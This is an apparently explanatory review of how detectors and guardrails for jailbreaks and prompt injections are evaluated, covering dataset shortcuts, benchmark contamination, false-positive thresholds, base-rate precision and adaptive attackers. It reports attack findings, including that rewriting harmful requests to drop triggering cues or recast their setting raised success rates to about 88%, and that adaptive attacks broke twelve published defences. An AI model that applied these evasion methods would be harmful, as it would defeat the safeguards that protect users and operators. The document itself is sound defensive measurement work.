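Part of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC, so he pooled the predictions of 17 different probes, one for each left-out dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The scores probably did shift between probes, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA to 0.73 for jayavibhav. Such shifts would still be a problem for an operator who has to fix a threshold in advance,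 but they are different from a failure to tell attacks and harmless prompts apart.

### Shortcuts that resist removal

To find out which cues were tied to particular datasets, Fomin needed features that a person could interpret. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to role-play, for example, and another to garbled characters. He then trained a probe on these features and measured how well each feature's weight survived when he left out a dataset:

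$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. The ratio $r_j$ is called coefficient retention. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, stays near 2.0 in most of the other runs, and drops to 0.06 in one, its retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature that kept only 3% of its weight when he left out jayavibhav. Negative retention means the feature's weight changed sign, so it counted towards an attack in one run and against it in another.

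Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) were shortcuts, as were 44% of those for Gemma. Llama's share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least one and a half times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack to anyone who compared only those rates.

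Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Because the measure takes the minimum, one bad run gives a low score to a feature that was stable in all the others. A genuine cue may also occur in only one dataset. For example, InjecAgent has the only attacks in the collection that appear in a tool's reply. A feature that responds to instructions in tool replies could lose most of its weight when InjecAgent is left out, even though a detector for AI agents should have such a feature.

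Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts he had identified, and the average AUC on left-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset improved by 2.8 points and another got worse by 2.4. Performance on these unseen datasets should have improved if the shortcuts were simply preventing the use of better cues. He concludes that other features carry much the same information and replace the shortcuts when they are removed. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

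Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, which changed the overall leave-one-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the probe so that a second classifier could not tell which dataset a prompt came from. Deleting the shortcut features for Gemma gave the best result. He did not tune all the methods exhaustively, but none came close to eliminating a gap of 8 points or more.

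In the remedy that did worst, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset before training the probe. This made the overall result 1.75 points worse, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points on average). Detection of LLMail-Inject attacks improved by 21.4 points, but detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34.4. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. This is plausible because a dataset often specialises in one kind of attack. For example, talk of secret passwords suggests that a prompt comes from Mosscap, but it is also a reasonable sign that someone is trying to extract a password.

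Adding training data can have a similarly narrow effect. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on extra harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar curated prompts, but many remained on prompts from public corpora.

### How closely a left-out dataset resembles deployment

A leave-one-out score estimates performance on new data better than a cross-validation score does, but Fomin acknowledges that it can understate or overstate the gap to deployment. It will understate the gap if the datasets resemble one another more than they resemble real traffic. For example, the Llama probe's accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both, because training on one list of harmful requests had helped the probe detect the other. Real attackers might use a style that none of the datasets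 contains, and no left-out dataset would reveal the probe's weakness to it.

Fomin found prompts duplicated across harmless datasets. When only one of those datasets is left out, copies of some of its prompts stay in the training data, so the probe has already seen them. He also used the leave-one-out results to choose the layer of each model for the four-model comparison, which makes those results a little too favourable.

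However, leaving out a dataset tests a weaker detector than the one that will be used. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) makes this point about heart recordings from several sources. Each test uses a model trained on one fewer source than the final model, so the estimate is likely to be somewhat pessimistic, especially when there are few sources. Splitting the same data more finely can't fix this, because the fix requires new sources. The effect could be large for InjecAgent, since leaving it out removes every attack of its kind from training, whereas a company that wanted to protect an agent with tools would include such attacks.

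Leaving out a dataset can also affect results on other kinds of attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that changing a detector's reference examples could improve its coverage of one family of attacks while reducing its coverage of others. Extra training data can even reduce accuracy. Accuracy on LLMail-Inject rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed BIPIA and InjecAgent from training.

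Leaving out a dataset made entirely of attacks also tends to make test results too pessimistic, because the remaining training data contain a smaller share of attacks and a model trained on them is slightly more likely to classify inputs as harmless. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that this effect tends to lower measured performance. In Fomin's collection, leaving out Mosscap reduces the share of attacks from 47% to 41%. He weighted the two classes equally in training, which should cancel most of the effect, but a tester who did not would underestimate the detector.

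A leave-one-out score is perhaps best read as a forecast of performance on the next public dataset, assuming that dataset differs from the existing ones about as much as they differ from each other. It predicts performance in deployment only if real traffic differs from the existing datasets by a similar amount.

### Wording that gives an attack away

Leaving out one dataset also fails to reveal a cue that nearly all the datasets share. Blunt wording is likely to be one such cue, because it is common in lists of harmful requests and later datasets borrow from earlier ones. For example, StrongREJECT takes 25 of its 313 requests from AdvBench.

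*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied how far probes depend on phrasing. Each probe was trained on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless prompts, and accuracy on further examples from the same two datasets was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the same task. The test therefore could not distinguish a sophisticated detector from a crude one, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues as the classifier.

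GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same innocent requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The subject stayed the same, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

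The probes sometimes did far worse than chance on unfamiliar attacks. Wang and colleagues trained one on harmful questions from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and it caught only 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench. The probe may have learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, which would explain the result because AdvBench consists mainly of instructions.

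*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench. It defines a triggering cue as a word or phrase with an overtly negative or sensitive connotation that seems designed to set off safety mechanisms. Some cues, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft", have that connotation inherently, while others, such as "without getting caught" or "step-by-step instructions", acquire it in a harmful request. These cues recur so often that many of the requests are nearly the same. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

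To measure the effect of the cues, Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, which left 207 requests. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without the cues while preserving its aim and details, then sent both versions to ten language models. An original request counted as a success if the model's response was unsafe. A rewritten request counted only if the response also served the original aim and was of practical use.

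| Dataset | Requests | Success rate, original | Success rate, cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

GPT-5.1 also judged the responses, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain such a large change. On a sample of 100 responses, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, which is more often than the experts agreed with one another.

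The cause of the change is less clear, because the rewriting removed the cues and also moved the requests out of their real-world setting, and a fictional setting is itself a well-known jailbreak technique. To separate the two effects, Golchin and Wetter would have needed one version that changed only the wording and another that changed only the setting. Their results show that models which refuse nearly all of AdvBench may comply when the same aims appear in another form, but not how much of the difference is due to the cues alone.

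The experiment also measured model refusals, and a separate detector might respond differently. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely use such overt language, but they did not compare the datasets with a sample of real attacks. Some people who misuse chatbots probably do ask bluntly, and AdvBench may be a fair test for their requests.

### New prompts and contaminated benchmarks

Another problem is that developers can train on public benchmarks. A benchmark is contaminated for a given detector if the detector's training data included the benchmark's prompts or close copies of them. A high score may then reflect memorization of those prompts. Contamination can be accidental, since popular attack prompts circulate in many collections. Outsiders often can't check for it because few developers publish their training data.

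Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of contamination by testing guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The ten models, all publicly available, are language models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young describes it as the best at generalising.

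These figures measure accuracy, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38%) were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%) were. A guardrail that lets almost everything through would therefore score much lower on the new prompts even if it caught the same share of attacks in both sets. Young's published results can be used to separate out the harmful prompts. He does not report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately, so the ranges below cover every possible result on them.

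| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's decline is almost as large as the accuracy figures suggest. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its detection rate hardly changed. Granite's small loss could also be entirely due to the mix of prompts. The model was stable, but it correctly flagged only about half of all harmful prompts. It passed one in eight and gave no usable verdict on more than a third. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt as a chat assistant would.

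Contamination is only one possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall. Young designed the new prompts to be difficult. Most of them present a request as business or research, while many of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly. Qwen3Guard might still have performed much worse on the new prompts if it had not been trained on any of the public ones.

Some of the new prompts are also ambiguous. Young gives two examples. One is the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" In the other, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. The first could come from anyone taking a security course, and the second is suspicious only if the claim is false. Annotator agreement on the new prompts was high, but even if annotators agreed that these two were harmful, a guardrail that passes them has not clearly made a mistake. The researcher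 who expected the prompts to succeed also wrote them, and with only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points.

Prompts can also remain difficult after years in public. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was 57% on a collection of jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. Developers could have trained on either, so difficulty evidently matters a great deal whether or not the prompt is new. Young says that his results cannot prove contamination and that a change in prompt style could produce the same gap.

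A cleaner test would compare a detector's results on prompts it was trained on with its results on similar, unseen prompts in the same setting. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) came close to this with PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose public training data include 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard detected 95.1% of injections on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant that uses tools for work such as banking and travel.

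That looks like contamination, but a second comparison makes this explanation less certain. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions as short, standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in the records of a simulated online shop, as a dishonest seller might. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. The comparison shows no sign that training on the instructions helped PIGuard detect them inside a tool's output, although it could miss a moderate advantage because the second group had only nine instructions.

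Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether the attack strings overlap. The results for another detector in the study, Horizon-Labs, support this. It was trained on inputs that resemble an agent's tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of those in the simulated shop, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Neither a contamination check nor the results on the two agent benchmarks would have shown that Horizon-Labs would miss most of the injections in BIPIA.

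## Harmless traffic, thresholds and base rates

Liu compared PIGuard and Horizon-Labs by setting each threshold on harmless examples from the benchmark being tested. This favours the detectors, as Liu acknowledges, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The harmless examples available then may be easier or harder than the operator's own traffic, or different in other ways. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a small error in the false positive rate can decide whether a detector is usable.

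### Harmless examples that are too easy

Testers often use general-knowledge questions as the harmless examples when they test jailbreak detectors. One harmless prompt in Fomin's collection is a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood, while one of the jailbreaks uses an invented conversation between two bots to seek instructions for making botulinum toxin. A detector could separate prompts like these by length or tone alone. Its false positive rate on the trivia would then poorly predict how often it flags harmless role-play or long technical questions.

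Fomin measured false positives on five harmless sources, testing each with a Llama probe that had not been trained on it. The threshold was always 0.5.

| Harmless source | Contents | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Questions and short instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied user prompts | 7.6% |
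| Enron | Company emails | 17.4% |

The overall rate was 6.8%, but a tester would have reported 0.4% using only Dolly and more than 40 times that using only the Enron emails.

The difficulty of the prompts can matter as much as their source. In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues compared several detectors on WildGuardTest, which has ordinary harmless prompts and 455 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. They work for 0DIN, a company that buys reports of new attacks, and SusFactor is their own detector.

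| Detector, default setting | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attack-like prompts flagged | JailbreakBench requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.4% | 50.6% | not tested |
| SusFactor | 1.0% | 24.2% | 9.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1.4% | 18.9% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 8.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.1% | 1.5% | 17.5% |

A different detector does best in each column. ProtectAI looks best on ordinary prompts but flags half of the attack-like ones. OpenAI's moderation service does better on attack-like prompts than on ordinary ones, probably because it classifies prompts more by harmful subject matter than by the form of the request. The prompts that are hard to classify may therefore differ between detectors.

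### Harmless examples that look like attacks

Researchers call it "over-defence" when a detector flags harmless text that resembles an attack. A typical case is flagging a question from someone who wants to know whether they can ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for over-defence called NotInject. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of prompt injections than in a collection of harmless prompts. A language model and three human reviewers then removed words that had no particular connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences using the remaining "trigger words", and the researchers checked them. The test has 339 sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

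ProtectAI's detector flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. It flagged only 2.8% of the harmless part of PINT, a general test set from Lakera.

Li and Liu describe an accuracy below 60% on NotInject as close to random guessing, but the comparison is misleading because every example is harmless. A detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.7% but caught only 28% of the attacks in the same study, so an over-defence score has to be read alongside a detection rate.

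Li and Liu also propose a remedy in the same paper. They fed their detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences added. The false positive rate fell from 35.7% to 12.7% on NotInject, but only from 18.6% to 14.3% on the study's other harmless prompts. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject sentences, from the same instructions.

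The finished detector also did badly on harmless tool outputs, which NotInject leaves out. Zhuowen Liu, who was not involved in building it, found that InjecGuard and PIGuard give identical scores, so results for one apply to the other. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including the confirmation "Password updated.", which it gave the maximum score of 1.00.

Li and Liu expected NotInject to miss some problems in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. Later tests have tried to fill this gap. *CAPTURE* (2025) places NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests from six areas, including Python programming, films and stocks, though a language model still writes the requests. Shire and Kim added harmless prompts about security from public corpora. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test set flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire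 and Kim also tried every threshold on three types of detector, and no threshold gave any of them both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts.

Such tests show where a detector makes mistakes but usually overstate how many it will make in use. Shire and Kim state that their rates are not deployment estimates.

An overall false positive rate, like a detection rate, is a weighted average, in this case of the rates on easy and hard prompts. ProtectAI's rate is 50.6% on hard prompts, which are harmless but resemble attacks, and 0.4% on easy ones. If 1% of a service's harmless prompts were hard, its overall rate would be 0.9%, more than twice the rate on easy prompts. More than half of the false alarms would be on that 1% of prompts, many of which might come from the same few people, such as security staff and novelists.

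### Harmless examples from another domain

Testing a detector on harmless text from a different domain than it will see in use can make it look better or worse than it will be. Liu obtained harmless tool outputs by running the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. No language model took part and no attack was present, so every flag was a false alarm. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs. Another detector, Qualifire Sentinel, showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text but 0.9% and 0.0% of the two sets of tool outputs.

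Liu ranked the detectors by false positive rate on AgentDojo and on τ-bench. The two rankings agreed more closely (Kendall's τ = 0.67) than the rankings by detection rate did (0.28). The false positive rates themselves still differed widely between the benchmarks; Prismor, for example, flagged 6.5% of outputs in AgentDojo and 46.2% in τ-bench. A test on someone else's agent may therefore help an operator rule out the worst detectors without giving a reliable estimate of the false positive rate on the operator's own agent.

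The instructions given to a language-model judge can have a similar effect. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify about 10,000 prompts, using four versions of the instructions.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
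| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last version, the security-analyst judge, has by far the best detection rate, at 93%. Its false positive rate averages 18.9% over several sources, which might be tolerable if a person reviewed the flags, but it flagged 40.6% of the harmless OpenOrca prompts and 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. It would therefore be of little use in an email assistant. A judge that flagged 93% of all emails at random would catch as many attacks and stop only slightly more harmless messages.

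The length and subject of harmless text can also raise false positive rates. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false positive rates for three detectors on long harmless documents. In Shire and Kim's tests, a simple word-based detector flagged 25.2% of harmless legal text while its detection rate stayed the same, so a test that measured only detection in the new domain would have missed the false positives.

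### Carrying a threshold to new traffic

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) chose the harmless data for *PromptShield* based on where a prompt-injection detector would run. A firm with one application only has to screen the requests its own software sends to the model, while a model provider also has to screen ordinary chats. These chats are very numerous, and users have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversations, so almost every alarm on them is false.

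The researchers set a threshold on application data and then applied it to harmless chats to see whether it would carry over. They did this for two versions of their detector, one trained without any chats.

| False positive rate on application data | Rate on chats, trained with chats | Rate on chats, trained without chats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
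| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

The mismatch was worst at the strictest threshold, where the version trained without chats had more than six times the intended rate. Training on chats nearly removed the excess but lowered the detection rate on application data at that threshold from 70.9% to 53.7%.

The very low false-alarm rates are estimated from few errors. The main test set has about 24,000 examples, including attacks, so a rate of 0.05% means at most about 12 false alarms. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.05%, a tester must run about 6,000 independent harmless examples without a false alarm. Jacob and colleagues also set their thresholds on the test data and say they should have used separate validation data.

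PromptShield is closer to deployment than a set of trivia questions, but it uses public instruction datasets in place of application traffic and has no tool calls or multi-turn conversations. It also excludes chats with even a slight sign of toxicity. An abusive message is not a prompt injection, and a deployed detector would have to let it through, so the remaining chats may be easier to classify than real ones.

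Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data. The organisers of the LLMail-Inject contest had set their detectors to a 5% false positive rate on fairly short calibration examples. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran them on 1,000 Enron emails. The two versions of a detector called TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, a language-model judge flagged 5.0%, and a text classifier flagged none. These detectors were set up for email, and the new examples were also emails. However, Fomin's probe, which was not trained on Enron emails, flagged 17.4% of Enron messages. TaskTracker was also one of the three detectors that did badly on *PIShield*'s long documents.

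Even the classifier's result of zero was not quite what the organisers intended. A detector that flags much less than its target rate has a stricter threshold than it needs and probably misses attacks that a looser threshold would catch.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A comparison at default settings may show only which developer chose the lower threshold. Fomin's comparison with Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, is a clear example.

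| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe, default (6.8%) | Probe, matched (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

At its default threshold, the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on three of the four types. When both have a false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe does better only on harmful requests.

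The result also depends on which harmless examples are used to match the false positive rate. About 63% of the probe's false alarms at the default threshold came from the Enron emails. An operator whose users never submit emails could probably lower the probe's threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. Another operator might need a higher threshold and catch fewer attacks, so the harmless examples should come from the operator's own traffic.

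Even when their AUCs are known, detectors should be compared on the same data and at a false positive rate the operator could accept. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, the first version of Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765). At a 1% false positive rate, however, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt Guard 12.8%. At 0.1%, Prompt Guard was ahead again, with 9.4% against 6.6%. Meta had reported, on different data, that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

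Averaging scores over several test sets creates a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks detectors by their mean F1 score on three datasets. One has 5,083 prompts from real chatbot users, about 7% of them toxic. Another, XSTest, has 450 invented prompts, including 250 safe requests written to contain alarming words. Equal weighting stops the largest dataset from dominating, but it also gives the 450 invented prompts as much influence as the 5,083 real ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes the results for each dataset, so an operator can give more weight to the one that most resembles its own traffic.

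Operators can set detectors to the same false positive rate on their own traffic without labelling all of it. When attacks are rare, the share of traffic that a detector flags is nearly equal to its false positive rate. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, real attacks add at most 0.01 percentage points to that share. This is negligible at a false positive rate of 1%, but at 0.05% real attacks could make up a sixth of all flags, so operators should read the flagged sessions and remove the real attacks from the count.

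### Precision and the base rate

Even an accurate false positive rate doesn't tell an operator how many of the flags will be real attacks. Suppose a detector screens $N$ sessions and a share $b$ of them, the base rate, are attacks. With a detection rate $d$, it flags $bdN$ attacks. With a false positive rate $f$, it also flags $(1-b)fN$ harmless sessions. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

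Take a detector that catches 93% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless sessions.

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 99.5% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 1.8% |

The detector has the same detection and false-alarm rates in every row. In the last row, a million sessions contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 93 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so reviewers would read about 55 flagged sessions for each attack they found.

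Rewriting the formula as odds shows which improvements would help:

$$\frac{\text{real flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

Here $d/f$ is 186, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 186. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Perfect detection would only raise $d/f$ to 200. For half of the flagged sessions to be attacks, the operator would have to reduce $f$ to about 0.009%, which means flagging about one harmless session in 11,000.

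When a threshold is applied to new traffic, any change in the false positive rate therefore changes precision by almost the same factor. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 70.9% of attacks, a false positive rate of 0.05% gives a precision of 12%. At the 0.32% rate that Jacob and colleagues found on chats, precision would be 2%.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false positive rate, 58% of its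 alarms would still be real. If it caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, he also thought that most people responding to alarms would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such studies in computer security, and his traffic figures were assumptions. The arithmetic applies to any detector, but how much precision an operator needs depends on what a flag does. If it only triggers a second automatic check, 2% precision may be acceptable. If it blocks the user at once, the number of innocent users blocked matters more than precision.

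Axelsson's example also shows why all three rates need the same unit. He grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, because an intrusion would usually leave several traces. Combining a false positive rate per record with a base rate per event would give the wrong precision. For AI systems, the unit might be a prompt, an action, a session or an account.

The choice of harmless examples also affects precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. When attacks made up 2% of runs, its precision was 11.7% with only the ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only the difficult ones. With the study's own mixture of the two, precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

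### False alarms over a session

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and a detector that checks each one has many opportunities for a false alarm. If the false positive rate per action is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 0.4% and 100 actions, this is $1 - 0.996^{100}$, so a rate that looks small for a single action would interrupt about 33% of harmless sessions.

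Errors in the same session are rarely independent, though. An agent may read the same file repeatedly, or a user may spend the whole session on security work. The expected number of false alarms is still 0.4 per session, but they concentrate in fewer sessions. Suppose the detector flags 4% of actions in one session out of ten and none in the others, which still averages 0.4% per action. Only about 10% of sessions then have a false alarm, but nearly every session of the affected kind has at least one, and these sessions average four each. Without any assumption about dependence, the share of sessions with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.4%, if every action in the affected sessions is flagged, to 40%, if no session has more than one false alarm.

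Liu's results on AgentDojo show the effect. The benchmark's 339 harmless tool outputs come from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30.1% of the outputs, and at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of the outputs, but they fell in only 53.6% of the tasks. If errors were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs, the task figures would have been about 71% and 74%. Unequal task lengths would lower both somewhat, but they can't explain the difference between the detectors, because both screened the same tasks. Prompt Guard's false alarms were more concentrated, so it would have stopped fewer tasks despite its higher false positive rate.

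## Attackers who respond to the safeguard

A long session gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm and an attacker many chances to get through. An attacker whose first attempt fails can change it, try again and keep whatever seemed to help. Security researchers call this an adaptive attacker. The attacks in a fixed dataset do not change in response to the detector.

### An average and a maximum

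Let $s(x)$ be the probability that attack $x$ gets past the safeguard and still does what the attacker wants. A test on a fixed dataset estimates the average of $s$ over the distribution $Q$ that the attacks came from:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[s(x)].$$

An adaptive attacker is looking for the best attack available:

$$\max_{x \in A} s(x),$$

where $A$ contains every attack that this person could find with the time, skill and money at hand. If $A$ includes the attacks in the dataset, the maximum can't be lower than the average, and it can be far higher. Suppose a detector always stops 98 of the 100 attacks in a dataset and never stops the other two. The average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds one of those two will get through every time.

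Nobody can try every attack, so no test directly measures the most that attackers can do. Testers report the best attack they found, which puts a lower limit on that maximum.

### Retries

An attacker can gain from trying again even without learning from failures. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for false alarms over a session, but here $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a detector stops 98% of attempts, $p$ is 2%, and an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

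However, real attempts are not independent. A classifier normally gives identical text an identical score, so an attacker gains nothing against the classifier itself by resending the same prompt. In the example with 100 attacks, an attacker who picked one at random and sent it fifty times would have a 2% chance of success, compared with a 75% chance if they tried fifty different ones.

Published attack success rates also grow more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results for five prompt-injection tasks repeated 25 times each on an earlier Claude model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude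 Opus 5 reports 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25 attempts | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |
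| Opus 5, coding, 200 attempts | 0.56% | 33% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use, 200 attempts | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) | 66% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Repeated successes there did not increase the number of scenarios broken, and in each of the other 13, 200 attempts were not enough to produce a success. In general, $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens as $p$ rises, so its average over easy and hard scenarios is lower than its value at the average $p$.

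The formula can also overstate the defender's chances, because it assumes that the fiftieth attempt is no better than the first, but an attacker who learns from failures will improve.

Retries also affect how useful a detector appears. In the coding test, Anthropic ran an older model, Opus 4.8, with and without detectors that inspect the results of tool calls. The detectors reduced the share of successful attempts by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 35%, from 23 to 15. The reduction in successful attempts is more relevant to operators who expect each attacker to try once, while the reduction in scenarios is more relevant to those who expect persistent attackers.

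### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much published test results depended on weak or fixed attacks. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections again, using methods that adjust to the defence. Most of these defences had let through almost nothing in their original tests. Some of the new attacks were automated, and others came from an online contest with more than 500 participants.

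Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

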